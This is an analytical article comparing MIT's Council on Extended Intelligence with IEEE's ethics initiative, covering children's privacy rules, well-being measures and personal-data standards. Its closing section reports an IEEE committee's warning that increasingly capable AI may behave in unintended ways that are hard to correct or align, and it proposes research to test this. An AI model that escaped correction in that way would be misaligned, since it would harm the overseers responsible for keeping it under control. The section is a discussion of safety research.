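The ICO's draft code had 16 standards, according to JD Supra's *ICO Launches Consultation*. The final version has 15 and has been enforceable since 2021. Other countries have copied it, and large technology companies have changed their designs, as 5Rights Foundation's *ICO's Children's Code Strategy 2024-25* (2024) recounts. The charity argues in *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* that stronger enforcement is critical now that children use chatbots and AI tools at school.

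It is hard to establish how much CXI contributed. The law firm Wiggin (2018) reports that the ICO published 85 responses. One came from Kidron's charity, 5Rights Foundation, which proposed ten principles for the code, beginning with the best interests of the child. The ICO's draft made those interests a primary consideration, but the idea comes from international law on children's rights, and other respondents probably raised it too.

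### Indicators of well-being

The third project was to produce a template that governments and organisations could use to measure prosperity "in terms of benefit to all". Rendtorff-Smith and Vikash Mansinghka, who wrote the chapter on indicators, made a good case for needing one. They noted that Canada's GDP grew more than five times as fast as its "comprehensive wealth" between 1980 and 2015. Comprehensive wealth includes natural resources, people's skills and social ties as well as buildings and money. GDP includes the value of timber sold without subtracting the loss of forest. Over the same period, Canada's stock of marketable natural assets, such as timber, minerals and farmland, fell by 17 percent per person.

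They were as critical of averages as of GDP. The chapter reproduces sixteen graphs in which two quantities have the same correlation, 0.5, but the points form quite different patterns. In one graph the data fall into two separate groups, and in another one extreme value lies far from the rest. An official who saw only the correlation could design the same policy for all sixteen situations.

The chapter offers a research agenda rather than a template. One part would give policymakers software for comparing existing measures, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the OECD's Better Life Index, and bring officials and local groups together in workshops. The chapter recommends probabilistic programming, which was the speciality of the MIT project where both writers worked. It may still be the right technique, but CXI did not compare it with alternatives.

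The other part would develop automated assessments of mental health. Researchers would draw on facial expressions, heart rate, eye movements, social media posts and mobile phone records, and check the results against clinicians' judgment. This plan is hard to reconcile with the chapter on digital identity, in which CXI attacked companies and states for tracking behaviour. Rendtorff-Smith and Mansinghka asked researchers to respect privacy when using phone records, but did not explain how a government could collect such intimate data without building the surveillance that CXI opposed.

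### The missing follow-up and Ito's resignation

CXI said it would publish the answers to its survey by the summer of 2019. A second report, due at the end of that year, would present results from all three projects and a text revised in response to the answers. Neither is on CXI's website, and CXI appears never to have published them. The missing survey answers are the more damaging omission, because CXI's main principle was participation and it had asked the public for help.

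In September 2019 Ito resigned from MIT over financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein, a financier charged with sex trafficking of underage girls. The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) recounts that Ito had accepted Epstein's money for the Media Lab and for his own venture funds. CXI lost a founder and its main link to the lab. But the resignation cannot be the whole reason CXI went quiet, because the survey results were already due when he resigned.

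CXI later changed its website, which had at first named the Media Lab as IEEE SA's partner, as the MIT Media Lab's project page still does. By November 2025 the website named only "MIT" and listed Ito without a title or an employer. CXI gave no explanation, but it may have wanted to distance itself from the scandal. The site still lists more videos as "coming soon", but its newest dated item is the announcement of EAD's first edition in March 2019. The last sign of activity is the removal of Ito's title, presumably in or after September of that year.

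The phrase remained in use after the council ended. In September 2021 the MIT Media Lab (2021) held a forum for chief executives called "Extended Intelligence". The Lab warned them of AI's dangers, but it also warned that those who stood aside would "lose out on the value-creation opportunities".

### Ochigame's criticism

Rodrigo Ochigame worked for fourteen months as a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group at the Media Lab and left in August 2019. In *The Intercept* that December, Ochigame argued that the talk of "ethical AI" Ito championed served technology companies seeking to avoid legally enforceable limits. In Ochigame's account, governments can leave ethics voluntary, require technical adjustments that cost companies little, or restrict and ban some uses. Ochigame argued that companies promote "ethical AI" because it keeps discussion to the first two options.

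The main evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, a group that five large technology companies founded and the Media Lab joined. In 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted advice to California on software that scores defendants to help judges decide whom to jail before trial. The draft discussed how to improve the scores, but Ochigame and several colleagues opposed any use of them. Ito complained in private that the group would "water down stuff we try to say", yet the lab remained a member. The account comes from one participant, but it quotes emails written at the time. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted it in *Economies of Virtue* (2022), a scholarly collection on AI ethics.

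Ochigame names neither CXI nor IEEE, but the criticism is connected to CXI through the people involved. Ito helped to lead CXI, and its members included a vice president of Google and Natalie Saltiel, who managed the $27 million ethics fund that Ochigame criticises.

CXI's proposals do not fit the first option, because it asked for legal rights over data and blamed "surveillance capitalism" partly on weak regulation. It also did not propose banning any technology. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union raised concerns in the report about the use of risk scores in criminal justice, which Ochigame's colleagues opposed, but CXI printed the comment without turning it into a demand. Several of CXI's suggestions, such as best-practice templates and tax incentives for businesses, fit easily under the second option, but a legal right to renegotiate or refuse the use of one's data does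 not, because it would threaten any company whose business depends on tracking people.

The charge is stronger against Ito's theory of change, which holds that culture matters more than rules. A company can endorse that theory and wait, because a change of culture has no deadline and no regulator. In its evidence to the ICO, however, CXI was trying to shape a rule, the children's code. The ICO takes the code into account when it uses its enforcement powers, and courts can accept it as evidence.

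## What the two bodies shared and where they differed

When CXI told the ICO that each child should have machine-readable privacy terms, IEEE already had a standards project on such terms for everyone. The two bodies also overlapped on what "intelligent" means and how to measure well-being, and some of their text is nearly identical.

### Two versions of one definition

In the first edition of EAD, IEEE called the term "AI" vague and conceded that intelligence and autonomy are hard to define. For practical purposes, it limited "intelligent" to "computational systems using algorithms and data to address complex problems and situations", including systems that improve by evaluating their earlier decisions. It called a system "autonomous" in a given domain if the system can still do its tasks when conditions there change. By that definition, a warehouse robot that finds its way around a moved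 shelf is autonomous in the warehouse, though it might not be on a street.

The Council on Extended Intelligence and the IEEE Global Initiative gave the same description of intelligent systems, made the same point about earlier decisions and used the same test of autonomy. The closing sentences of the two passages are also identical except for the title of the publication. Neither passage cites the other.

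CXI objected to "AI" mainly because the term encourages people to imagine machines as human. It also said that "intelligent" was only a synonym for a system's "capability" and did not describe an inherent trait. EAD's contributors did not go that far.

CXI published its version a month earlier, but IEEE was already finishing EAD, so the dates do not show who wrote the definition. In its December 2017 draft, IEEE explained its choice of "A/IS" without defining intelligence or autonomy, but closed with nearly the same words about the broadest application of ethical considerations. That sentence therefore began in the Global Initiative. The definition could have come from either body, or from Havens, who ran both.

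IEEE used the phrase "extended intelligence" in the 2017 draft, in a sentence about the need for clear indicators of benefit, and replaced it with "autonomous and intelligent systems" in the first edition. It may have done so because it planned to standardise its terms before the final edition. The draft predates CXI's mission statement, so CXI cannot have supplied the phrase. Ito's earlier writing is a more likely source.

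### Well-being as a test for products and for countries

EAD's second principle makes well-being a measure of success because a legal, profitable and safe system can still harm people's mental health, autonomy or sense of self. IEEE recommended that designers use the best available and most widely accepted measures of well-being. An appendix to the well-being chapter includes a "Happiness Screening Tool for Business Product Decisions".

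IEEE 7010 turned this principle into a procedure. The paper *IEEE 7010* (2020), which Havens co-wrote with Schiff and Ayesh, offered it to people who design, deploy or buy AI. According to *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020), the assessment includes internal analysis, consultation with users and other affected people, and data collection, and the team repeats it as the system develops. It covers twelve domains of well-being, including health, work, community, culture, government and the environment.

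Suppose a company is developing a driverless taxi service. Its staff would first list the people the service could affect and how they expect it to affect them. They would then consult passengers, taxi drivers, and residents who never use the service. If residents feared more traffic, the company could identify the environment as a concern and air pollution as a specific effect. It would measure pollution, change the service if the results were bad, and assess it again. A review limited to biased or unexplained decisions would probably miss the pollution.

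The Council on Extended Intelligence (CXI) proposed assessing countries, cities and communities with "enlightened" indicators that would take account of future generations, cultural differences, inequality, and people's freedom and hope as well as their basic needs. Hruy Tsegaye supported this with the example of Ethiopia, where GDP had grown quickly under a leader Tsegaye called a tyrant while people were unhappy.

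Both bodies drew on the OECD's Better Life Index, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and a 2009 report on economic measurement commissioned by the French president. EAD treated such measures as good enough for designers to use, while CXI wanted to improve them first. CXI's criticism of averages is a problem for anyone who uses IEEE 7010, because a developer who looked only at average life satisfaction would count a chatbot as a success if it made most users slightly happier and a few much lonelier.

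The two efforts should have helped each other, but the reference list for CXI's chapter on indicators includes neither EAD nor the IEEE 7010 project. In its survey, CXI asked engineers how these indicators could be built into technological systems, which was the subject of IEEE 7010. Havens must have known about both efforts, since he co-chaired the committee that inspired IEEE 7010. But the chapter's two authors worked at MIT and were not among the Global Initiative's leaders.

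The Global Initiative's 2017 draft already had well-being among its general principles and P7010 among its projects, so its interest in well-being did not originate with CXI. IEEE later promoted the finished standard under the heading "Beyond GDP", which would also have suited CXI's third project.

IEEE's Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative now continues the work of IEEE 7010 and EAD's well-being chapter. Its organisers favour systems thinking and participatory methods, as CXI did, but they do not mention CXI. The word "flourishing" does not prove a connection either, because IEEE used it in the 2017 draft.

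*Measuring What Matters in the Era of Global Warming* (IEEE, 2020) is another publication that could plausibly have come from either body. Its call to put people and planet ahead of "power and profits" closely resembles CXI's mission statement. But the catalogue record lists no authors and mentions neither body. It lists only the committee for Industry Connections, the programme to which the Global Initiative belonged. This is slight evidence for the Global Initiative, but the programme included many other groups, so the paper can safely be credited only to IEEE SA.

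### Who sets the terms for personal data

EAD's contributors thought that online consent had failed. People face so many long, unreadable conditions that they click "accept" to get to the service. IEEE recommended giving people an online agent to decide, case by case, who may process which data and for what purpose.

IEEE's P7006 project was to set out the technical elements of a personal data AI agent. StandICT.eu's *Personal Data AI Agent Working Group* describes a personal AI that would act as a person's proxy when machines make decisions with one another. If a shopping app asked for a customer's location, for example, the agent would check the request against the customer's rules and could allow the app to use the location for one delivery but not for advertising. IEEE authorised the project in March 2017, with Katryna Dow as chair of the working group.

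P7012, now IEEE 7012, is simpler because it does not need an AI that learns a person's values. According to IEEE (2026), it works like this:

1. An independent, non-business organisation keeps a list of standard agreements.
2. A person, or software acting for that person, offers a service one or more agreements from the list.
3. The service accepts one of them or there is no agreement. The standard does not cover negotiation over the terms.
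4. Both sides sign electronically and keep matching records, which they can use in an audit or a dispute.

The arrangement reverses the usual one, in which a website writes the terms and its visitors accept them. Supporters outside both bodies included Customer Commons, which coined the nickname "MyTerms" and worked for the creation of the standard. Doc Searls, editor-in-chief of *Linux Journal* according to InfoQ's *MyTerms* (2026), chaired the working group and was neither a CXI member nor one of the Global Initiative's leaders. Adoption remains a problem after publication because services that profit from tracking have little reason to accept stricter terms. IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* describes a new activity that could develop training, certification and a plan for bringing the standard into use.

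The Council on Extended Intelligence (CXI) used "digital twin" both for the copy of a person that companies assemble from data and for something the person could control. It wanted twins that mirror people's values, and asked in its survey whether a twin could get a person's own terms honoured online. In this second sense, a twin does much the same job as the agent in P7006. The overlap is unsurprising, since Dow chaired P7006 and co-wrote CXI's chapter on data.

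The proposal to the ICO was closer to P7012, except that families would write their own terms. IEEE 7012 makes people choose from a fixed list, which is less personal but much easier for a service to process. A fixed list may also be more private, because a child who sends every website a description of their development gives away sensitive data.

### Which way the ideas travelled

Data agency became one of EAD's general principles only after December 2017. The draft published that month had five: human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and awareness of misuse. The first edition added data agency, effectiveness and competence. IEEE announced CXI between the two versions, with data agency among its goals, but the timing alone doesn't show that the principle came from CXI.

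But the draft already contained much of the substance. In it, IEEE wrote that people have the right to define access to their data and give informed consent to its use. The committee responsible was then called "Personal Data and Individual Access Control", and by 2019 "Agency" had replaced "Access Control" in its name. CXI had not settled on a term either, since its website uses both "data symmetry" and "data agency".

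Outside events could also explain the change. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and that same year the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. IEEE mentioned both when it explained the new principle.

Influence between the two bodies is even harder to trace because they had people in common. If Dow and Havens took the same idea to both, it could have appeared in each without either body influencing the other. The order of publication does not show which body influenced the other, because the later text may have been written first. Dated drafts and committee minutes from 2018 could show who proposed the principle and why.

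### The division of roles

| | Global Initiative | CXI |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Volunteers on subject committees; more than 250 in December 2017 and more than 1,000 by 2019 | 86 named members who agreed with a vision statement |
| **Method** | Committees drafted recommendations, took public comments and revised them | Three project teams wrote a report and asked for answers to a survey |
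| **Audience** | Technologists, educators and policymakers | The same groups and the general public |
| **Outputs** | EAD and proposals for standards, courses and certification | A report, an essay, a webinar, interviews and advice to the ICO |
| **Power to start a standard** | Could propose one, and had this as a stated goal | No stated role |

The first edition of EAD credits none of IEEE's fourteen ethics projects to CXI. This is weak evidence that CXI had no influence on standards, because eleven of the projects were already in the December 2017 draft, and the Standards Board had authorised a twelfth, P7012, two weeks before the meeting that produced CXI's mission statement. That leaves P7011, on news sources, and P7013, on facial analysis. CXI's members included Joy Buolamwini, a Media Lab researcher known for work on bias in facial analysis, but that does not show that CXI proposed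 P7013.

CXI's members could also contribute to standards work outside CXI. StandICT.eu's *IEEE P2089* lists a project on digital services for children whose title names the principles of 5Rights, Beeban Kidron's charity, but not CXI.

### Open committees or an invited council

The Global Initiative welcomed new volunteers, and anyone could join a 7000-series working group for free. More than 400 people had joined one by December 2017. But the Global Initiative's first hundred members came largely from North America and the European Union, and commenters found its first draft rather "Western". IEEE responded by recruiting members from countries such as Mexico, Iran and Thailand, commissioning a report on AI ethics in newer members' regions, and creating a committee on the world's ethical traditions.

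The Council on Extended Intelligence (CXI) almost certainly added members by invitation. Its website lists them by name and invites the public to answer the survey, but offers no way to join. The 86 people listed include some from Brazil, China, Ethiopia and Taiwan, but 28 give an affiliation with MIT or Harvard.

An invited council can attract a minister or a famous economist who would not serve on a drafting committee, but it is an awkward choice for a body devoted to participation. Jim Dratwa, a CXI member from the European Commission, warned in CXI's own report against letting any small group, however expert, define the common good for others.

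A researcher could find out how much the difference mattered by comparing the comments IEEE published on its drafts with the changes it made. For CXI, the same comparison would require the unpublished survey answers. Correspondence from 2018 could confirm how CXI chose its members.

### Better products or better measures of success

The Global Initiative's mission was to educate, train and empower everyone involved in designing AI, and its standards set out how organisations should develop and assess systems. CXI wanted to change what governments measure and how the public talks about technology. A team using IEEE 7010 to assess a chatbot that makes money from long conversations would ask whether those conversations harm users. CXI's members would also ask why the company's investors and the government count the extra hours of use as growth.

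In practice the two bodies often worked on both sides of this division. EAD has 71 pages on law and only 16 on methods for ethical design, and its contributors, like CXI, criticised GDP. CXI recommended a technical format for children's privacy terms. Eileen Lach, who helped to edit EAD, used CXI's report to ask how companies could move from shareholder value to societal well-being. The bodies differed in emphasis, and their members could support both without contradiction.

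The two bodies had a real disagreement only if product standards can work without a change in companies' incentives. The best test would be to follow companies that assess a product, find that it harms well-being and learn that fixing it would reduce profits. If most of them fix it anyway, CXI's wider reforms are less urgent than its members thought. If most record the harm but leave the product unchanged, IEEE 7010 needs the changes in incentives that CXI wanted.

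### Whether highly capable AI is a distinct safety problem

The Global Initiative had a committee on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human abilities). Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah chaired it, and neither is on CXI's list of members.

IEEE warned in its summary of the committee's chapter in the 2017 draft that, "according to some theories", unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous and harder to correct as systems approach and surpass AGI. It thought some designs for such systems probably could not be aligned with human interests. It therefore said developers should work out how a design will perform as it becomes more capable.

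IEEE did not fully commit to the idea. It attributed the main warning to "some theories" and put "alleged" before "Artificial General Intelligence" in the summary's heading. The first edition omitted the chapter, but IEEE said it could still appear in EAD or elsewhere after review, so the omission is not evidence that IEEE rejected the argument.

The Council on Extended Intelligence (CXI) had no equivalent of the Global Initiative's AGI committee, and worried more that people would misunderstand machines or use them to gain power over others. It asked the public whether thinking of AI as a "capability", instead of a "killer robot" or a living thing, made them less fearful or confused. Vint Cerf of Google warned against putting too much faith in what are only tools. Stephen Welby of IEEE came closer to the AGI committee's concern, saying that people would need to understand how these tools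 behave "in ways we don't know how to achieve today".

Tsegaye disagreed most clearly with the report's approach. In the heading above Tsegaye's comment on conscious AGI, CXI warned against equating machine intelligence with human consciousness. Tsegaye also asked whether people were ready to "babysit such a powerful entity" and whose values "this alien" would learn. The question about values resembles both the AGI committee's concern with alignment and CXI's concern about who takes part in design.

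CXI's preferred word does not remove the danger, because the AGI committee warned about what systems can do, whether people call them intelligent or merely capable. CXI neither answered nor rejected that argument, and its silence may only reflect its choice of subjects.

Researchers could test the underlying claim by giving increasingly capable systems the same tasks under the same supervision, and recording how often they behave in unintended ways and how hard that behaviour is to detect and correct. If correction becomes harder as capability grows, highly capable AI needs safety work of its own, however well its designers consult the public.
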